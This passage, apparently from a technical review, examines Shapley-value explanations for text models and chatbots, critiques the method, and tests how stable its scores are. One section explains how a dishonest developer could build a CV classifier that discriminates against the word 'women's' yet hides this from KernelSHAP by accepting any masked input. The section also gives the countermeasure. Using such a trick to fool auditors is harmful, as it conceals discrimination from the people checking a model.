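*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) was an early attempt to explain chatbot answers this way. The method runs the model on every version of the prompt with one token missing, and on a random sample of other subsets. It measures how similar each answer is to the answer to the full prompt by word overlap, giving rare words more weight. A token's score is the average similarity when the prompt includes the token minus the average when it doesn't. The method then normalises the scores.

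This average is not the Shapley value. If the program runs all the subsets, the average weights them equally and gives the Banzhaf value. If the program runs only the prompts with one token missing, the average ranks the tokens exactly as single deletion does.

Anything in between mixes the two and distorts the scores. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, and the program runs ten prompts that each omit a different token, plus ten random subsets. The first group has an average similarity of 0.9 and the second 0.5. Consider a token that has no effect and appears in half of the random subsets. Nine prompts from the first group and five from the second contain it, and their average similarity is 0.76. The other six prompts, one from the first group and five from the second, average 0.57. The token therefore gets a score of 0.19 before normalisation, when it should get zero.

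Banzhaf values, which weight all subsets equally, are less affected by random answers than Shapley values, just as they were less affected by training noise in *Data Banzhaf*. For 10 parts with all 1,024 outputs, decoding noise in a Banzhaf value is about $0.06\sigma_d$, compared with $0.22\sigma_d$ for a Shapley value. Running every subset is feasible for ten paragraphs, so this advantage is available in practice.

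Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts. The original words scored 0.033 higher on average than the inserted ones. Scores assigned at random also showed a difference of 0.017, so the margin is modest. They acknowledge that TokenSHAP's scores vary between runs and leave the study of their stability to later work.

### Fewer, larger pieces

The most effective way to reduce the number of answers the model must generate is to score larger units. With 25 sampled orders, a 200-word prompt requires 5,000 answers if each word is scored, but only 250 if its ten sentences are scored instead. Monteiro Paes and colleagues score sentences first, then split only the most important ones into phrases or words. They also use only methods for which the number of answers grows in proportion to the number of units, including L-Shapley.

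A sentence scored as one unit does not always get the sum of its words' scores. In the earlier "not half bad" example, each word gets 1/3, so "half" and "bad" together get 2/3. If "half bad" is treated as a single unit, it gets 1/2, and so does "not". The scores depend on how the prompt is divided, so two analysts who divide it differently can get different scores and both be right.

*SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied Shapley values to *skills*, the written instructions that guide an AI agent through a task. The researchers divided three skills into 9 to 11 blocks each and ran the agent with every subset of blocks, up to 2,048 per skill. Each subset's value was the share of three test tasks that the agent completed. Removing the blocks with the highest Shapley values lowered the success rate faster than removing the blocks that ranked highest when each was deleted on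 its own.

With three tasks, the value can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which is too coarse to make small scores reliable. One block in a ten-block skill scored −0.019. If a single task had had the opposite result when the agent ran without that block, the score would have changed by 0.033, enough to reverse its sign. Liu and colleagues ran the experiments at a temperature of zero, but they report no repeated runs that would show how often a task's result changes.

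### Crediting retrieved documents

Search services that answer questions directly usually retrieve a few documents and have a language model write an answer from them. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) treats the documents as players and computes their Shapley values separately for each token of the answer. Patel and colleagues want publishers to be paid according to their contribution.

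The direct approach generates and grades an answer for each subset, or 64 answers for six documents. MaxShapley generates none. It takes the existing answer, has a language model split it into key points, and asks how well each document supports each point. The value of a set $I$ of documents is

$$U(I) = \sum_j w_j \max_{i \in I} v_{ij},$$

where $v_{ij}$ is the support of document $i$ for point $j$ and $w_j$ is the point's weight. Only the best supporting document in the set counts for each point.

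A program can compute this function's Shapley values exactly by sorting the scores. Suppose three documents support a point with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0. The first two share the support up to 0.6 equally, so each gets 0.3. Only the first provides the remaining 0.3, so its total is 0.6. The third gets nothing. Because Shapley values are additive, the program can then sum each document's values over all the points.

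Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley with GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, on 295 questions from three collections, with six documents per question. MaxShapley used less than 6% of the tokens that the full Shapley calculation needed. On two collections, its Kendall's tau with the full Shapley values was above 0.5, and KernelSHAP needed seven to nine times as many tokens to reach the same agreement. On the third, MS MARCO, agreement was only moderate, and KernelSHAP needed four times as many tokens to match it.

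A tau of 0.5 means that the two rankings put about a quarter of the document pairs in a different order, which is a lot if money depends on the ranking. However, the full values are an unreliable standard because they came from the judge that scored equivalent answers 0.3 and 1.0. MaxShapley matched human relevance labels better than the full calculation did on two of the three collections. On MuSiQUE, the overlap between MaxShapley's top documents and the labels was 0.88 out of 1.

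MaxShapley's values are exact only for its own value function, which takes the maximum over documents and so cannot represent two documents that are useful only together. For example, if a point requires one fact from each document and each document alone scores 0.5 for supporting it, the pair still scores 0.5. The method also never removes a document from the prompt, so it measures which documents support the answer, whether or not the model used them.

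### How stable are the scores on recent models?

The clearest measurements come from Chen and Guo, who used GPT-5.2 to rate the risks described in companies' annual reports on a scale from 0 to 10. They treated the section under each risk heading as one player. For Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 report, which has about 20 pages of risks under six headings, they repeated the calculation 30 times. Six headings have only 64 coalitions, so the differences between runs came from the model, not from sampled orders.

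| Heading | Average score | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 4.04 | 0 |
| Market and liquidity | 2.75 | 0 |
| Operational | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Legal and regulatory | 1.01 | 0.67 |
| Strategic and reputational | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| General | 0.22 | 0 |

Chen and Guo's confidence intervals imply that a single run typically differs from the average by 0.2 to 0.3 points for the first five headings. This is small compared with the gap between the first two headings, which never changed places, but several times the gaps between the middle three. If the middle three were ordered randomly in each run, their average changes in rank would be 1, 0.67 and 1, almost exactly what Chen and Guo found. They call the rankings highly consistent, which is fair for the large differences. As they point out, averaging the runs is legitimate because Shapley values are linear in the outputs.

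There is little evidence on frontier models for single words. Naudot and colleagues tested one small commercial model on lists of symptoms, and Chen and Guo's stability figures cover three companies' reports and no unit smaller than a whole section. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) varied the temperature and random seed for token scores on open models. It found that the quality of methods based on removing text changed markedly with these settings, while the quality of its own method changed by less than 1%. These results measure how good an explanation is, not whether two runs rank the same words first. Repeating Yang and colleagues' comparison of five seeds on a chatbot would take about 25,000 generated answers for each 200-word prompt.

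## Do accurate Shapley values show what the model relied on?

Even without sampling error, Shapley values depend on what the analyst substitutes for the missing words. Critics also argue that exact Shapley values can mislead users about the model, whichever substitute the analyst chooses.

### What replaces a missing word

The simplest way to remove a word is to delete it and close the gap, but this can create phrases that were not in the text. Deleting "lighting, superb" from "bad lighting, superb acting" leaves "bad acting", although the reviewer praised the acting. Mask tokens or padding keep "bad" and "acting" apart, but the classifier must then process symbols that real reviews don't contain. An analyst can also write a neutral phrase for each gap, as Chen and Guo did for financial sentences, or have a language model fill it.

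Lin and colleagues distinguish three ways of filling gaps. *Baseline removal* always uses the same filler. *Marginal removal* draws fillers from other texts, whether or not they fit the remaining words, and averages the outputs. *Conditional removal* also averages the outputs but draws only fillers that fit the remaining words, which a language model can do approximately.

For example, suppose a collection contains only two-word reviews, half ending in "superb" and half in "dreadful". The first word is "simply" in 90% of the "superb" reviews and "utterly" in the other 10%. For the "dreadful" reviews, these percentages are reversed. The classifier ignores the first word. It outputs 1 for "superb", 0 for "dreadful" and 0.2 for a mask token. Here are the exact results for "simply superb".

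| | Baseline (mask token) | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with no words | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output with "simply" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Output with "superb" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of "simply"** | **0** | **0** | **0.2** |
| **Score of "superb"** | **0.8** | **0.5** | **0.3** |

The baseline scores compare each word with a mask, and the marginal scores compare it with the words that usually fill its position. The conditional scores measure how much each word helps someone predict the output. "Simply" gets a conditional score of 0.2 because it makes "superb" likely, although the classifier never uses it. The null-player axiom doesn't prevent this because it applies to the value function, not the classifier.

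*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a debate about whether such indirect influence should count. An auditor may want to count it, because a lender's model can ignore ethnicity but use a postcode that stands in for it. A developer who wants to know which inputs the model uses would find a score that includes indirect influence misleading.

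Conditional scores also depend on how the analyst counts words that always occur together. Kumar and colleagues show this for a feature with an exact copy, and it also happens with text. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only when a text contains both "visit" and "San Francisco". In the training texts, "San" and "Francisco" always occur together, and neither "visit" nor the city's name makes the other likely. If the analyst counts the name as one unit, it gets 1/2 and "visit" gets 1/2. If the analyst counts it as two words, "visit" gets 2/3 and each half of the name gets 1/6, so the name's total falls to 1/3. With mask tokens and a classifier that outputs 1 only when all three words are present, the name's total would be 2/3.

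One proposed remedy averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so that an effect gets no credit if it adds nothing beyond its causes. This gives up the symmetry axiom, and Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend on how much the analyst knows about the causes. It's also unclear what would make one word in a sentence the cause of another.

### Texts unlike any in the training data

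Baseline and marginal removal avoid these problems but run the model on inputs unlike those it was trained on. BERT's pre-training hid only about 15% of the tokens, and ordinary reviews contain no mask tokens. The Shapley formula puts about 85% of its weight on texts with more than 15% of their words missing.

A dishonest developer can exploit the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP creates. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real data but behave differently on these inputs. In a text version, a classifier might reject every CV that contains the word "women's" but accept any text with a mask token in it. For a 100-word CV with that word, the output is 0 (reject) for the full text and 1 (accept) for every other coalition, since each has at least one masked word. By symmetry, each of the 100 words, including "women's", gets a score of −0.01.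 These are the exact Shapley values, so more sampling would not reveal the discrimination.

Conditional removal defeats this trick because realistic fillers contain no mask tokens. If the fillers rarely restore "women's", that word gets a score close to −1. However, averaging over ten fillers takes ten times as many model calls, and the scores also depend on which fillers the language model tends to produce. An analyst who suspects such a trick can also replace only "women's" and run the classifier again.

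Some methods also treat absent words as players. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models*, point out that when every word in the vocabulary is a feature, KernelSHAP switches on words that are not in the text, and these words can then get high scores. They instead compute Shapley values for the CNN's filters. Each filter responds most strongly to one short phrase in the text, and they give that phrase the filter's score.

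### Do the axioms fit the purpose?

Kumar and colleagues also argue that rules for dividing a payoff fairly don't necessarily produce good explanations, and they question additivity in particular. Without it, a method could also give null players zero and split the total equally among the other players. In "not very good", the words "not", "very" and "good" would then each score −0.67, so the scores wouldn't show how the words' contributions differ.

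Additivity rules out the equal split, and Shapley values are sensible for additive models. For other models, they can be as uninformative as an equal split. For example, if a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets the same score. With inputs of 10, 1 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 1/3, even though the inputs differ greatly in size.

Lundberg and Lee's consistency property can replace additivity in the uniqueness proof, so the Shapley value doesn't depend on that axiom. But this doesn't make the scores for the product more informative. Reporting interactions alongside the scores is a better reply. Chen and Guo asked a classifier from Meta which industry the sentence "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace" describes. It gave these probabilities for finance:

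| Words kept | Probability of "finance" |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.16 |
| AI | 0.03 |
| lending | 0.82 |
| AI, lending | 0.33 |

The Shapley values are −0.31 for "AI" and 0.48 for "lending". The interaction is 0.33 − 0.03 − 0.82 + 0.16 = −0.36. "AI" lowers the probability by 0.13 alone and by 0.49 next to "lending", and its Shapley value is the average of these two effects. A user who also has the interaction can recover both effects. However, listing interactions makes the explanation long, since a 50-word text has 1,225 pairs of words, and larger groups can interact too.

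Kumar and colleagues also draw on research showing that people want to know why one thing happened *rather than another*. Shapley values compare the output with $v(\emptyset)$, which may be an average that no real input produces. Analysts can answer this objection by choosing a baseline that means something to the user. Chen and Guo had GPT-5.2 rate how the risks in the shoe company Crocs's annual report changed between 2020 and 2021, using the 2020 text as the baseline. The total change was 5.33. Financial and accounting risks contributed 2.80 after an acquisition increased the company's debt, and economic risks contributed −0.70 as the effects of the pandemic eased. An empty baseline would have given a breakdown of the total risk in 2021 instead of the change since 2020.

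### Irrelevant features with the highest scores

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, object to Shapley values on logical grounds. They call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. An irrelevant feature is therefore never needed to keep or change the prediction.

One of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples has the same logic as a burglar alarm that sounds if its switch is on and exactly one of three doors is open. The switch is on and all the doors are closed, so the alarm is silent. The closed doors guarantee silence whether the switch is on or off, so the doors are relevant and the switch is irrelevant. But if missing features take random values, each door gets a Shapley value of −0.12 and the switch gets 0.17, so the irrelevant feature has the largest score. Huang and Marques-Silva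 prove that such cases exist for any number of features that is four or more.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features. The model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1. If the first feature is 0, the output is −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when the second is 1. For the input (1, 1), the first feature guarantees the output but its Shapley value is 0, while the irrelevant second feature gets 0.25. Adding the first feature before the second raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, and adding it after the second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1, so its two contributions cancel.

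Conditional removal doesn't help in this example, because the features are independent. A fixed baseline of (0, 0) gives scores of 0.5 and 1, so the irrelevant feature still scores higher. A baseline of (0, 1) gives −0.5 and 0, which agrees with the logical definition. An analyst would already have to know the model to choose the right baseline.

The critics' solution keeps the Shapley value but changes the value function. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the Shapley value fundamentally flawed for explaining models, but *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the value function. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes a new function that is 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. With this function, each door gets 1/3 and the switch gets 0. In the two-feature example, the first feature gets 1 and the second gets 0.

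nuSHAP, a program by Létoffé and colleagues, estimates these scores with Castro's sampling algorithm, which is Sample Shapley with a different value function. They compared its rankings with those of the SHAP package on ten tabular data sets and a set of handwritten digits. The average overlap, where 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.84 for the iris flower data to 0.00 for the digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the tools, a claim that is too strong for the iris data but fair for several of the larger sets. The low agreement shows that the choice of value function matters in practice, but it doesn't show which function a user should prefer.

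A guarantee is difficult to check for text because, with a vocabulary of 30,000 words, two missing words have 900 million possible replacements. nuSHAP can check a sample of inputs instead, but if that sample consisted of other reviews, hardly any would have the same words in the same places. A set of words that matches no other review passes the check automatically.

The examples show that a score of zero doesn't mean a feature has no effect. But turning on the switch does make the alarm more likely to sound when the state of the doors is unknown. That is a reason to give the switch a positive score when measuring average effects, though someone who wants to know why the alarm is silent now should look at the doors. Reporting the spread of the contributions would at least reveal the cancellation in the two-feature example, where the first feature's contributions have a standard deviation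 of 0.25.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Users often want to know what would happen if they changed the input. Kumar and colleagues give an example with a single number $x$, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and the model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$. The average output is 0. A person with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2, so the Shapley value of $x$ is also 2. Any change to $x$ would lower the output, because 2 is the maximum, even though the high Shapley value might suggest raising $x$ further.

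*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Its theorem covers every method that satisfies efficiency, which the paper calls completeness, and a weak form of additivity. Suppose a user uses a feature's score to decide between two hypotheses about how the output responds to small changes in that feature. If the class of possible models is rich enough, the guaranteed rate of true positives is no higher than the worst-case rate of false positives, so in the worst case the score does no better than a coin flip.

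The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with one feature, where efficiency makes the score equal to the output minus the average output over the baseline inputs. Suppose two models both output 0.8 for the input in question, but one is rising at that point and the other is falling. Each model can be changed far from that input so that its average output is 0.3. Both then get a score of 0.5, so you can't tell from the score which model is rising.

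The theorem assumes continuous inputs, though Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to features with more than a few distinct values. For word deletion, the same point can be shown without the theorem. The three models have identical scores for "not very good", but adding "good" to "not very" changes the output by −1 in the original model, 1.5 in the additive model and 4 in the third.

Trained models might be regular enough to avoid the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image data sets, and trained ten neural networks on each. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but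 no method beat chance on the images. The experiments did not include text.

They propose defining the question and querying the model directly. In one calculation, about 20,000 model calls are enough to detect with over 90% reliability whether a smooth model responds to small changes in ten pixels. Direct queries can take far fewer calls for text. Testing the deletion of each word in a 50-word review takes 51 calls, and trying ten replacements for one word takes 11. Sample Shapley with 25 orders takes 1,251 calls and answers either question less directly. It remains suitable for the narrower purpose of dividing the difference between two outputs among the words.

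### Requirements from finance

Chen and Guo defend Shapley values for text by testing them against what a financial analyst would expect. They prove that Shapley values with a fixed baseline meet several such requirements:

- If one word gives at least as high an output as another in every context, it gets at least as high a score in the same position. When "stable" replaced "strong" in the earlier sentence about earnings, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.57.
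- If keeping one phrase and replacing another always gives at least as high an output as the reverse, the first phrase scores at least as high.
- If a word raises one model's output at least as much as another model's in every context, its score is at least as high for the first model. They use this to compare companies too: "earnings" scored 0.61 in a sentence about Coca-Cola and 0.36 in the same sentence about Amazon.

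They also prove that diminishing and increasing effects carry over to the scores. But they show that comparing different words across different models, such as "gross margin" for one company and "earnings" for another, is not valid in general.

These results rule out some absurd explanations, such as a negative score for a section of a report that can only add risk. But the proofs derive properties of the scores from the model's behaviour, and a user needs to infer the behaviour from the scores. A higher score for "gross margin" than for "earnings" doesn't prove that "gross margin" gives a higher output in every context. In several examples, Chen and Guo infer the required behaviour from the meaning of the words instead of testing it in all contexts.

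The requirements don't single out the Shapley value either. Deleting one word at a time, with the same fillers, satisfies every requirement in the list. It meets the second because the deletion scores of two phrases differ by exactly the difference between keeping only the first of the two and keeping only the second, with the rest of the text intact. Single-word deletion does lack efficiency, so the case for Shapley values still depends on wanting scores that add up.

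In Chen and Guo's most practical example, they use Shapley values to diagnose a classifier from Meta, which gave a hedge fund's description a 64% probability of belonging to the technology sector and 14% for finance. The phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning" scored 0.50 for technology, while "quantitative investment management" scored 0.11 for finance. Chen and Guo suggest that the model is insensitive to some financial terms and may need further training. The scores are a good way to find such a hypothesis, which could then be tested on new sentences with the same terms.

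### Tests that mask the top words

The usual way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to remove the top-scoring words and measure how much the output changes. Chen and colleagues tested L-Shapley and C-Shapley this way. Chen and Guo removed whole sections of annual reports, and removing the sections with the largest scores changed GPT-5.2's risk rating far more than removing those with the smallest.

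Such tests can favour methods that remove words in the same way. If a test removes one word and measures how much the model's output changes, no method can beat single-word deletion with the same filler, because that method's scores are those same measurements. Chen and Guo's test used the same baseline as their Shapley values, so a method that fills gaps with realistic words would be at a disadvantage, even if its scores better described how the model handles ordinary text.

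If the model responds strangely to mask tokens, the same error affects both the explanation and the test. In the biased CV classifier example, masking any word changes the output from 0 to 1, so every ranking gets a perfect result. Redundant words can instead make a correct ranking look wrong. In the review with 20 interchangeable words of praise, the output doesn't change until all 20 are removed, so the ranking appears to fail at every earlier step.

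Testing the explanation with a different filler from the one used to compute it removes part of this advantage. For example, an analyst could compute the scores with mask tokens, then replace the top words with neutral phrases or a language model's suggestions. If the top words matter under several fillers, the result is less likely to be an artefact of one of them.

A stronger test uses a classifier known to rely on a particular word. The tester adds a rare word to some of the training texts, makes the label depend on it, and trains a classifier. The classifier may still have learned something else, so the tester must also insert and remove the word in new texts and check that the output changes accordingly. If it does, the explanation should rank that word first.

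A single planted word is an easy case, since single-word deletion and Shapley values should both find it. A rule that either of two planted words can trigger is a harder case, because single-word deletion misses both words when they appear together.
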